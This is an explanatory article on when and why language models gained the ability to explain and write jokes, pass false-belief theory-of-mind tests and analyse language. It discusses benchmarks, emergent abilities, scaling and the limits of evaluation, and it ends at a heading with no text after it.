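# Why humour, theory of mind and linguistic reasoning came late to language models

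## What does it mean for an ability to lag and then arrive?

A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. For several years language models wrote fluent prose and answered factual questions, but did badly when researchers asked them to explain a joke, keep track of a character's mistaken belief, or draw the grammatical structure of a sentence. Psychologists call the skill of working out what others believe, want or know *theory of mind*. Linguists call the skill of analysing language, as opposed to using it, *metalinguistic ability*. Models improved quickly at all of these between about 2022 and 2026, and researchers still disagree about why the improvement took so long and whether it was as sudden as it looked. The disagreement is partly about words, because "late", "sudden" and "arrived"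 can each mean several things, depending on how developers train models and how researchers test them.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple calculating units, joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Before training, a separate program splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. One widespread method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "highest", which this method turns into "high" and "est".

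The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the training program looks up which token really came next, and it then nudges the parameters so that this token would have received a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers, and the collections run to trillions of tokens. The average error is the loss. For a text of T tokens,

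loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. If the probability were one in two, the loss would be about 0.69. The loss is an average over every token, and a pun may depend on a single word in a long page, so a model can get much better at puns while its loss barely changes.

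Scale means the amount of computation, data and parameters that go into a model. The three hang together: the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D). Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Loss falls smoothly as scale grows. Van Duijn and colleagues reproduce the formula that Chinchilla's developers fitted to more than 400 models:

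loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The formula predicts a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and about 2.00 for OpenAI's older GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens of training data. Developers can calculate this before they pay for a training run. They had no comparable formula for individual abilities, which is why the timing of those abilities surprised people.

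A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Post-training covers everything that developers do after pretraining. They fine-tune the model on example instructions with good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward can come from people's preferences between answers or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

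This last kind of training produces reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, or series of intermediate steps, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is "ground" and sits dry until it is "drowned". A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and then forced each line to fit. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and settled on the coffee bean.

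### How a test produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, which means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. Guessing would earn 25 per cent when each question has four options, 50 per cent when it has two, and close to zero when the model must write out an exact answer. Some scoring rules allow one attempt, while others count a question as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Researchers may also put a few worked examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting), just one, or none.

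A test score can overstate a model's ability. If the test questions were in the training text, the model may have memorised the answers, which researchers call contamination. Good results on tidy questions also often fail to carry over to messier work outside the test, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

### Emergent abilities, and three ways to draw the curve

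An ability that appears abruptly is usually called "emergent", a term that comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and argues that nobody could therefore have predicted it by extending the trend of the smaller models. On a graph, the score stays near the level of guessing until the models reach a certain scale, then rises well above that level.

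Three-digit addition is a standard example. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies of 1 per cent for a model with six billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The GPT-3 series has no model between the last two sizes, so the sharp rise could begin anywhere between them. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists many more cases, and *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes nuanced humour among the standard examples.

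Krakauer and colleagues object to this use of "emergence". In the study of complex systems, they argue, the word means a reorganisation that permits a new and simpler description of the system, as fluid dynamics does for a mass of molecules. The reorganisation need not be sudden, and an observer's surprise does not show that it has happened. Havlík (2025), however, argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the networks show emergence of the same kind as physical and biological systems. The dispute matters less than it might seem for deciding when an ability arrived, because Wei and colleagues' definition concerns only test scores at different model sizes.

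Even on that definition, the threshold for an ability can differ between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which two older models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, scored near chance, while a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM, trained with less computation, did better than chance. They suggest that better training data or changes in design explain the gap. Nobody has tested the differences one by one, because the training runs would cost too much.

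Researchers can also plot ability against training steps instead of model size, by saving copies of a single model as it trains and testing each one. Jumps appear in these graphs too. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* describes an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In a phenomenon called grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples in, say, modular addition but fails on new ones, then solves the new ones after much more training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a transition that showed in counts of correct words and measures of vocabulary but not in the ordinary loss curve. There may be earlier signs inside the network, and Barez, Wu and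 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the search for them as a distinct research topic.

The third axis is calendar time, usually plotted as the best score of any public model at a given date. Newspapers and most users see progress this way. This axis also mixes together more kinds of change than the other two, because models released a year apart differ in size, data, post-training and how much reasoning they do before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* charts leading scores from April 2023 to November 2025 and shows mathematics results rising markedly with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. That rise reflects a change of method at least as much as a change of size.

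Results can differ widely depending on the axis. Suppose a company tests its models on 100 puns and counts how many each one explains correctly.

| What varies | Puns explained | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| Size: 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, all fully trained | 2, 4, 70 | sudden |
| Training steps: the largest model at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its training | 14, 28, 43, 57, 70 | gradual |
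| Calendar time: the company's best product in January, April, July and October | 4, 4, 4, 70 | sudden |

All three rows describe the same skill in the same company's models. The top row shows a jump partly because the company built no models between 10 and 100 billion parameters. The jump in the bottom row appears because the company sells only finished models. If it had also released half-trained copies, customers would have seen steady improvement.

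### Lag and arrival

An ability can be late in two senses. It can come later than other abilities of the same models, or later than observers expected.

GPT-3 is a clear example of a model in which an ability lagged. The largest version got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right but, when given one worked example, did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. That is a strange order for a language model to learn things in. GPT-3's developers suspected a plausible cause, that the model reads only from left to right, and suggested training a comparable model that reads in both directions. About two years later, as Wei and colleagues recount, Google scaled PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters, and the larger version beat chance without that redesign.

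Different abilities are hard to compare because they share no common unit. Scoring 60 per cent on a set of puns may be harder or easier than scoring 60 per cent on a set of sentences to parse. A claim that one ability lagged behind another is therefore strongest when the gap between them is wide, or when people find the later task easier.

Showing that an ability arrived later than expected takes different evidence, namely a record of what people predicted beforehand, and the answer depends on whose predictions are used. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences, notes that ChatGPT, when it came out, seemed to have capabilities that some people had thought were a decade away or impossible. An ability may therefore be among the last that a model acquires and still come years before experts expected it, which could well be true of jokes.

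An ability arrives when a model crosses a stated threshold on a stated test. Unless both are specified, the arrival has no definite date. On a well-known benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, from chemistry to law, GPT-3 did better than guessing in 2020, but models did not reach 90 per cent until the mid-2020s. The result can also depend on details of procedure. With several worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached about 55 per cent on Word in Context, slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but it did no better than guessing on the official test questions.

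A stricter test nearly always gives a later date for an ability's arrival. It might require an expert's level rather than an average person's, ask for an explanation rather than a choice between options, or add distracting material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that irrelevant details in a mathematics problem can lower a model's accuracy considerably. So two researchers can give dates years apart for the same ability without either having made a mistake.

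### Why these abilities seemed to belong to people

Humour, theory of mind and linguistic analysis attract attention partly because people have regarded them as uniquely human. Aristotle wrote that no animal but the human being laughs, and jokes draw on shared customs, a sense of what the listener expects and some idea of what embarrassment is like, all of which machines seemed bound to lack. In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, and their colleagues have argued about it ever since. Human children usually come to understand around the age of four that another person can believe something false. Many linguists hold that only humans have language with full grammar. Analysing that grammar takes further skill, because most native speakers cannot draw a syntax tree until someone teaches them how. Havlík now describes many abilities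 of language models as indistinguishable from those "previously attributed only to humans". Krakauer and colleagues also grant that the models have capabilities, but regard intelligence, in the sense of doing more with fewer ideas, as proven only in people.

### Candidate explanations for the delay

- The scoring rules gave no credit for partly correct answers, and so hid steady progress until it was nearly complete.
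- The models were too small; Wei and colleagues note that a task with many consecutive steps may need a network with at least about as many layers.
- Each ability depends on several simpler skills and appears only once the weakest of them is good enough.
- The training text left out the necessary information, or the division into tokens kept it from the models.
- Pretraining alone was not enough, and the abilities had to wait for fine-tuning and reasoning training, which either created them or brought out what was already there.

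## When did language models begin to understand jokes, and can they write them?

Language models did not begin to understand jokes on a single date, because they acquired the skills involved years apart. These skills include seeing what is in a cartoon and explaining why its caption is funny. Predicting which of two jokes an audience will prefer has turned out to be harder for models than explaining either one, and writing a joke that people laugh at is another separate skill. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides visual humour into recognition, interpretation and generation, and warns that progress in labelling jokes does not automatically carry over to explaining or writing them.

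Most of the evidence comes from the weekly caption contest of *The New Yorker*. The magazine prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. Other readers rate these online as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3), and the editors then choose three finalists. Zhang, Jain and colleagues released more than 250 million of these ratings, from 365 contests, in *Humor in AI* (2024). The average caption scored 1.2, and the ten best in each contest averaged only 1.8.

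*Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a cartoon from the contest as an example in HumorBench, its test of joke explanations. In the cartoon, a man in a suit with an American flag on his lapel speaks from a podium in a forest clearing. Aides stand behind him while a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds look on. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote."

To get the joke, a model must see that the candidate is a man and his audience is made up of animals. It must also know that people insult politicians by calling them weasels, and notice that the word here also means the animal. An explanation that mentioned only the absurdity of campaigning among animals would be true but would miss the pun. Whether readers preferred this caption to its rivals depends on their taste, which a model can't determine from the drawing or the pun. A model that managed all of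 this might still be unable to write a funny caption for the same drawing.

### Seeing what is in the cartoon

Jack Hessel and colleagues set an early test in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2023). They showed models a cartoon with five captions, four of them from other cartoons, and asked which one belonged to it. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The best model that worked from the image scored 62 per cent, and people scored 94 per cent.

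A wrong match could mean that the model misread the drawing or that it missed the joke. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, tested the reading of drawings separately. They checked descriptions of 379 cartoons by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, and found mistakes in 89 of them, or 23.5 per cent. GPT-4o described a man selling hot dogs to a woman at the foot of a pyramid as two tourists with a map. It described two snakes, one of them halfway through swallowing an animal, as a turtle facing a snake, and nobody could explain a caption about the swallowed animal from that description.

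OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, did much better. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) gave it the matching task with the original images, and it chose correctly 83.3 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that reads only text, scored 74 per cent from human-written descriptions of the cartoons. Reading the drawing is therefore no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models, though it remains one for small models. A seven-billion-parameter model that Vural and colleagues had trained on cartoons still mistook a Viking for the Grim Reaper because of the shape of his weapon.

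It is hard to say how close o3 came to human performance. Vural and colleagues also tested 21 ordinary participants, who matched 53 per cent of the captions, far below the 94 per cent that Hessel and colleagues had reported. A professional caption writer matched them all. The two studies probably recruited very different people, and o3 scored higher than Vural's participants but lower than Hessel's. The results may also be contaminated, because the magazine publishes its finalists and some of them may have been in o3's training data. The professional may have remembered some of them too.

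### Explaining the joke

The first striking examples of joke explanations appeared in Google's April 2022 paper on PaLM. Given a prompt with two worked examples, the model explained a joke about a whale that Google had hired to help its computer-chip team communicate between pods. PaLM pointed out that a pod is both a group of whales and a cluster of Google's processors. The developers presented a few such examples but no overall score, so they showed that a model could explain a joke but not how often it would do so.

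GPT-4 could not yet explain jokes as well as people. When Hessel and colleagues gave it accurate descriptions of cartoons and asked it to explain the captions, readers preferred a person's explanation in more than two-thirds of comparisons. In the same year, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting found that ChatGPT could correctly explain most of the jokes it told most often. But it also made up plausible explanations for lines that contained no joke, which suggests that it learned what an explanation of a joke sounds like somewhat before it could reliably identify the joke.

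An expert who worked with Zhou and colleagues judged that more than 85 per cent of the explanations by o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, captured what was funny about a caption. If a model can explain jokes when an expert approves five in six of its explanations, this ability arrived with o1-preview in September 2024.

HumorBench, which followed in July 2025, made the test more exact. Narad and colleagues collected about 300 captioned cartoons from the contest and from a commercial cartoon library. They wrote a text description of each drawing, so the test leaves out the problem of seeing. For every caption they also listed between one and three elements, short facts that any correct explanation has to include. The weasel cartoon has two:

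- The caption refers to the common insult of calling politicians weasels.
- It plays on the two meanings of "weasel", the animal and the insult.

The model receives the description and the caption, and explains the joke in under 200 words. GPT-4o then checks the explanation against each element and gives a pass or a fail. The score is the share of passes across all 499 elements. Narad and colleagues started with 655 elements and rewrote or dropped those that the grader marked inconsistently. A former chief cartoon editor of *The New Yorker* reviewed 30 elements and found them all fair.

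o3 came first with 87.5 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 all scored about 80 per cent.

The reliability of these figures depends on the grader. Narad and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts on 92 per cent of 300 verdicts. It passed about 15 per cent of the answers the experts failed, and failed about 6.5 per cent of those they passed. They therefore call the grader lenient and treat its scores as upper bounds.

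For the best models, however, the grader's errors lower the score slightly. If a model covers 90 elements out of 100, the grader will wrongly fail about six of those 90 and wrongly pass one or two of the other ten, so the model scores about 86. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true score of about 69 per cent, so the grader overstates scores below that level and slightly understates those above it. If the error rates were the same for o3's explanations, its score of 87.5 per cent is a little too low.

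Reasoning training accounts for part of the progress. DeepSeek built R1 from its ordinary model V3, and both have the same design and 671 billion parameters. On HumorBench, V3 scored 72.2 per cent and R1 79.8. A related model, R1-Zero, did nearly as well as R1, although its reasoning training used only mathematics, science and programming problems. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, trained to reason on mathematics and code, also scored higher than the model it was built from.

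These models were not trained on any extra jokes. They must already have learned from pretraining what a weasel is and what people call politicians, and training on equations made them better at combining such facts. More reasoning did not always help, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 80.4 to 83.6 per cent with a short chain of thought, but fell when Narad and colleagues allowed a longer one.

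Narad and colleagues also collected the 100 elements that models missed most often. On these, o3 scored just under 60 per cent, R1 and R1-Zero 51 per cent each, and V3 40 per cent. The scores are low partly because the elements were chosen for being missed. Wordplay makes up 19 per cent of the hard elements, compared with 24 per cent of the whole set, so written puns were, if anything, slightly easier for the models than other jokes.

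Some of the hard jokes look simple to people. In one cartoon, a shark with a swimmer standing on its back asks another shark for help with the groceries, and only 40 per cent of models made it clear that the swimmer is the groceries. In another, a man sits contentedly on a giant egg while a woman wonders how to tell him that it isn't his. Explanations had to mention that humans do not lay eggs, and 27 per cent of models did so. Some of the others may have understood this but thought it not worth stating, as a person might. That would not explain why, in a cartoon where an elf receives a message from Santa that goes "way beyond jolly", no model recognised a boss making advances to an employee.

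### Predicting which joke an audience will prefer

A language model can be good at explaining jokes without being good at predicting which ones people will like. In the standard test, a model sees two captions for the same cartoon, one from the top ten in the readers' vote and one from around 1,000th place, and has to choose the funnier. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. Zhou and colleagues ran this test on successive models and found hardly any improvement. OpenAI's o1 scored 69 per cent, GPT-4.1 67.5 per cent and o3 67 per cent, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo in 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 58 per cent. The model that led HumorBench by a wide margin was no better than its predecessors at predicting readers' votes.

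People find this hard too. Crowd workers paid by Zhang and colleagues chose correctly only 61 per cent of the time, so models had already reached the level of an average person in 2024. Zhou and colleagues tested five experts, all well-known cartoonists, editors or podcast hosts connected with the contest, who averaged 78 per cent. Bob Mankoff, who created the contest, scored highest, with 85 per cent. He also co-wrote this study and several others on the subject, which all rely on the taste of one American magazine's readers.

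Zhou and colleagues then tried to make a model match the experts. They corrected the faulty descriptions, supplied explanations of both captions, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the readers' votes. They trained it on 5,580 caption pairs from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons.

| What GPT-4o had to work with | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Original descriptions, some of them wrong | 70% |
| Corrected descriptions | 73% |
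| Corrected descriptions, explanations by GPT-4o | 71% |
| Corrected descriptions, explanations by o1-preview | 76% |
| Fine-tuning on votes, corrected descriptions, no explanations | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuning on votes, original descriptions, explanations by o1-preview | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuning on votes, corrected descriptions, explanations by o1-preview | 84.7% |

The previous best was 67 per cent. Correcting the descriptions added about three points. Good explanations added three points before fine-tuning and five after, while GPT-4o's own explanations made its choices slightly worse. The votes added the most, nearly nine points on top of everything else.

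Telling GPT-4o to judge as a *New Yorker* reader, an editor or a lawyer in her fifties had little effect. It lacked information about this particular audience, which fine-tuning on a few thousand examples supplied. The fine-tuned model matched the experts' majority vote, at 84 per cent, but it had learned only the average taste of one group of readers. On a harder version of the test, with captions ranked about 30th and about 300th, it got 63 per cent and the experts' majority got 66 per cent.

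Disagreement among people limits how high any score can go. Two experts chosen at random agreed on 77 per cent of the easier pairs and 68 per cent of the harder ones, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The professional caption writer whom Vural and colleagues tested agreed with the crowd on only 60 per cent of the easier pairs and 40 per cent of the harder ones, so a model with the same taste would be marked wrong on the rest.

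Vural and colleagues tried to teach models the structure of a joke as well as readers' preferences. They start from a theory, held by psychologists and linguists since the 1970s, that a joke sets up an incongruity, something that clashes with expectation, and then resolves it by supplying another way to read the scene. In the weasel cartoon, the incongruity is a politician who campaigns among forest animals and claims to be one of them. The use of "weasel" as an insult resolves it, because in that sense he really is a weasel.

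Their training has three stages. The model first trains on discussions and guides by people who write captions. It then trains on worked analyses that DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people checked. These describe the scene, identify what is odd in it and test which caption makes sense of the oddity. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the right caption, with extra rewards for analyses that refer to what is in the drawing and follow professional advice on style.

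This method raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen on Hessel and colleagues' original ranking test from 56 to 76 per cent. Ordinary participants got 66 per cent and o3 got 63 per cent. The paper attributes most of the improvement to the worked analyses, but its results for the smallest model support this less clearly. The analyses alone raised that model's matching score from 43 to 47 per cent, while reinforcement learning alone raised it to 57 per cent.

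The gain also failed to carry over to a similar test. On Zhou and colleagues' caption pairs, the trained 72-billion-parameter model chose correctly in 63 per cent of the easier pairs, fewer than o3, and in 51 per cent of the harder ones, about what guessing would achieve. It seems to have become better at finding the point of a caption and at picking the winners in one collection, without learning much about why readers prefer one good caption to another.

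General progress may have resumed since. Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, found that GPT-5 agreed with the readers' ranking 73.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 68.5 per cent. But they used only 200 contests, so the five-point difference could be chance.

Results are weaker outside the magazine. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used records of an online party game, *Cards Against Humanity*, in which a player sees a sentence with a gap and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 4,947 of the same rounds. They picked the player's card between 13 and 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Choosing the card that players pick most often overall, without reading the sentence, would have matched the player's choice 19 per cent of the time.

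Each round in that study records one person's choice, and nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed, so the highest possible score may be low. More tellingly, the models agreed with one another in 21 to 45 per cent of rounds, well above their agreement with people. Part of this agreement came from shared biases that have little to do with the joke. Four of the five models chose cards about bodily functions considerably more often than players did, and several favoured particular positions in the list.

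### Writing a funny joke

Early chatbots wrote very few jokes of their own. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times in 2023, 90 per cent of the answers repeated 25 patterns, according to *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026). One frequent answer was the old joke about the scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field.

Models of the same generation could compete with amateurs when given a more specific task. Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz of the University of Southern California, in *How Funny Is ChatGPT?* (2024), asked ChatGPT and members of the public to invent funny meanings for acronyms, fill gaps in sentences and mock a friend's singing. Raters who did not know who had written each answer ranked ChatGPT above 63 to 87 per cent of the human writers, depending on the task. In a second experiment, ChatGPT wrote headlines in the style of the satirical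 newspaper *The Onion*, and students found them as funny on average as real *Onion* headlines.

Zhikun Wu, Thomas Weber and Florian Müller got a more mixed result with internet memes in *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (2025). Some participants worked on their own to caption well-known meme pictures, others worked with a language model, and GPT-4o wrote another set of captions by itself. Other people rated GPT-4o's memes highest on average for humour, creativity and how much they would want to share them. Among the very best memes, however, the funniest were by people working alone.

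Models did much worse against the winners of the *New Yorker* contest. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write ten captions for each cartoon and compared them with the readers' top ten. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions 34 per cent of the time. A former editor at the magazine preferred them 1.6 per cent of the time and complained that AI captions were too wordy.

The 34 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because crowd workers are unreliable judges. When Zhang and colleagues had them compare the top ten captions with human captions ranked around 1,000th, the workers preferred the lower-ranked captions in roughly 36 to 44 per cent of cases. Claude did no better than that against top-ranked captions. The comparison is rough, because the cartoons were different and only six people rated Claude's captions, but it suggests that Claude wrote about as well as the entrant who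 comes 1,000th out of 6,000. That entrant is ahead of five in six competitors, which is close to where Gorenz and Schwarz placed ChatGPT among members of the public.

The studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. Claude's ten captions were all that it wrote, while the human ones were chosen from thousands. A model could also write thousands and let readers choose, but it would probably gain less because its captions are more alike. On a measure of how much captions for the same cartoon differ in meaning, the human top ten scored 0.75, Claude 3 Opus 0.68 and GPT-4o 0.58. If a writer's jokes are all similar, the best of them will not be much better than the average. This is consistent with the results of the meme study and with ChatGPT's 25 jokes.

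By 2026 researchers were testing stronger models, though several had replaced human judges with cheaper AI ones. Zhang and colleagues had already shown how much the choice of judge can affect results. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Claude's captions to the top ten human captions 54 per cent of the time, while crowd workers preferred Claude's 34 per cent of the time and the expert 1.6 per cent.

This makes some later claims hard to accept. Shang and colleagues designed a system in which a model looks for what is incongruous in a cartoon, follows chains of association (from coffee to milk to a cow, for example) and searches a collection of jokes for related ideas. For a drawing of a meeting with enormous coffee cups, it produced "HR says we can expense a cow now". When GPT-4o wrote the captions, GPT-5, acting as judge, chose them over the contest's top-ten human captions 66 per cent of the time. It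 chose captions from the closest rival methods about 62 per cent of the time, so the system's own contribution is modest. Human readers would need to judge the captions to show that the system beats the contest's winners.

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) ran a tournament between nine models, which wrote jokes in response to news headlines and other prompts. GPT-5 came first, winning 84 per cent of its comparisons, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came second. A seven-billion-parameter model that Ajayi and Mitra had trained to write jokes came third on one set of prompts and fourth on the other, ahead of several much larger models.

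That small model had some advantages in the tournament. Ajayi and Mitra write in *HumorGen* that it learned from jokes by Kimi K2 and a Qwen model, after Meta's Llama 3.3 had picked out the best ones. Llama 3.3 was also the tournament's main judge, and the second judge was another Qwen model.

Ajayi and Mitra checked the judges against three people on 90 pairs of jokes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the three people was 0.42, and adding Llama to the group made it 0.43. Llama is thus about as good a judge of these jokes as one more person. But models wrote all the jokes in the tournament, so GPT-5's victory shows only that it writes funnier jokes than the other eight models.

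## When did they pass tests of theory of mind, and what does passing show?

Theory of mind is easier to test than humour because the questions have right answers that don't depend on taste. In mid-2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 became the first model to pass a strict version of the best-known test, but that test consists only of questions about short stories. Models took about two years longer to become good at changing what someone else believes, and many still do badly with a partner who knows less than they do.

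### One story and its controls

In a false-belief task, a character believes something that the reader knows to be false, and the reader has to predict what the character will think or do. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) tested 11 language models on 40 of these tasks. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside.

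The model then has to complete two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what is inside, which checks that the model has followed the story. In the other, she phones a friend to say what is in the bag she has found, which checks whether the model can predict her belief. The right answers are "popcorn" and "chocolate". GPT-4 gave both in all 1,000 attempts.

A model could get these answers without keeping track of Sam's beliefs. It might treat characters in such stories as always wrong, or repeat whatever is on the label. Kosinski therefore added three controls, in which a small change to the story gives Sam a true belief:

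- Sam looks inside the bag before she reads the label.
- The label is correct.
- A cousin phones to tell Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and she believes it.

In each control, Sam should tell her friend about popcorn. Kosinski also swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, making eight scenarios with 16 sentences to complete. A model solved the task only if it completed all 16 correctly. A model that chose between the two words at random would do so about once in 65,000 attempts.

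In half of the tasks, someone moves an object while another person is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The correct answer is that John will look in the basket when he comes home. In the controls, John watches the move, Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark puts the cat back in the basket.

The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children a similar story in the early 1980s. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) reports that none of the three- and four-year-olds got it right, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

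### How a stricter rule changed the date

In October 2022 the evidence still suggested that language models lacked theory of mind. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) concluded that the ability does not emerge automatically in large pretrained models. They contrasted this weakness with GPT-3's ability to write stories with emotional ups and downs much like those in human stories.

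Four months later Kosinski posted the first version of his study, which had no true-belief controls. In it, davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from November 2022, solved 90 per cent of the tasks. Its score fell to 60 per cent after he changed the stories as reviewers recommended, and then to 20 per cent after he added the true-belief controls. GPT-4's score fell much less under the same changes, from 95 to 75 per cent.

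In the final results, neither the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters nor the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 solved any tasks. GPT-3's January 2022 successor solved 5 per cent. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT solved 20 per cent in March 2023, the same as davinci-003. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent in June 2023, matching the average six-year-old in earlier studies. Those studies usually required fewer correct answers to pass, so the comparison puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage.

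Davinci-003 was the first model to pass the tests without the controls, only a month after Sap and colleagues had reported that models lacked the ability. GPT-4 was the first to pass with the controls, seven months later. The later date is more credible, because a model that predicts Sam will be wrong even after she has looked inside the bag is not tracking what she knows.

The strict rule also magnifies small differences between models. If a model gets each sentence right 90 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get all 16 right in only about 19 per cent of tasks. If it gets each sentence right 98 per cent of the time, it will solve 72 per cent of tasks. The real mistakes were not independent, since davinci-003 lost 40 points on the true-belief controls alone. Even so, GPT-4's lead on single sentences may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

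### Altered stories

The psychologist Tomer Ullman quickly replied to Kosinski's first version. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) made small changes to the stories that should have reversed the answers. In one, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should not mislead her. The model still predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that theory of mind had "probably not" emerged in language models. He added that researchers should start from a strong presumption against it, and that a later model might well pass his variations.

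Natalie Shapira and colleagues then ran broader stress tests and also found that small alterations caused models to give wrong answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, describe the suspicion behind such tests as the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but took his cues from the people around him. A model might likewise respond to the wording of a false-belief story without representing the beliefs in it.

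One of Kosinski's two objections to Ullman's argument was that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight variations that davinci-003 failed, which shows that the model can fail but not how often it does. Kosinski later measured how often with his own controls, and the results largely supported Ullman's argument for davinci-003 but not for GPT-4.

The other objection was that a model might fail for reasons unrelated to beliefs. Kosinski compares this to an intelligence test question that poor children got wrong because they did not know what a regatta was. A model may similarly not understand what "transparent" implies. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by changing the transparent-container story one step at a time. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in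 it. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated this explicitly, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

This explains the failures but doesn't entirely excuse them. People usually work out what someone believes from what that person can see, so a model that misses that connection will often get beliefs wrong outside the test too.

Sceptics also suspect that the tests were in the models' training data. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) attributes most of the models' success on the traditional tests to this. This explanation is less convincing for Kosinski's tasks. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote them in August 2021, and the models' training data ended the following month. Even a model that had memorised similar stories would have needed to adapt the endings to fit the controls.

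More recent alterations are much harder. Melanie Sclar and colleagues wrote a program that generates stories in which characters come and go, talk and move things, and then searches for the ones that models get wrong. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) reports that accuracy on such stories fell to 9 per cent for GPT-4o and to zero for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. These are worst-case scores, because the program searched for failures. Adults sometimes fail altered stories too, so failure alone does not distinguish models from people.

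### Irony and beliefs about beliefs

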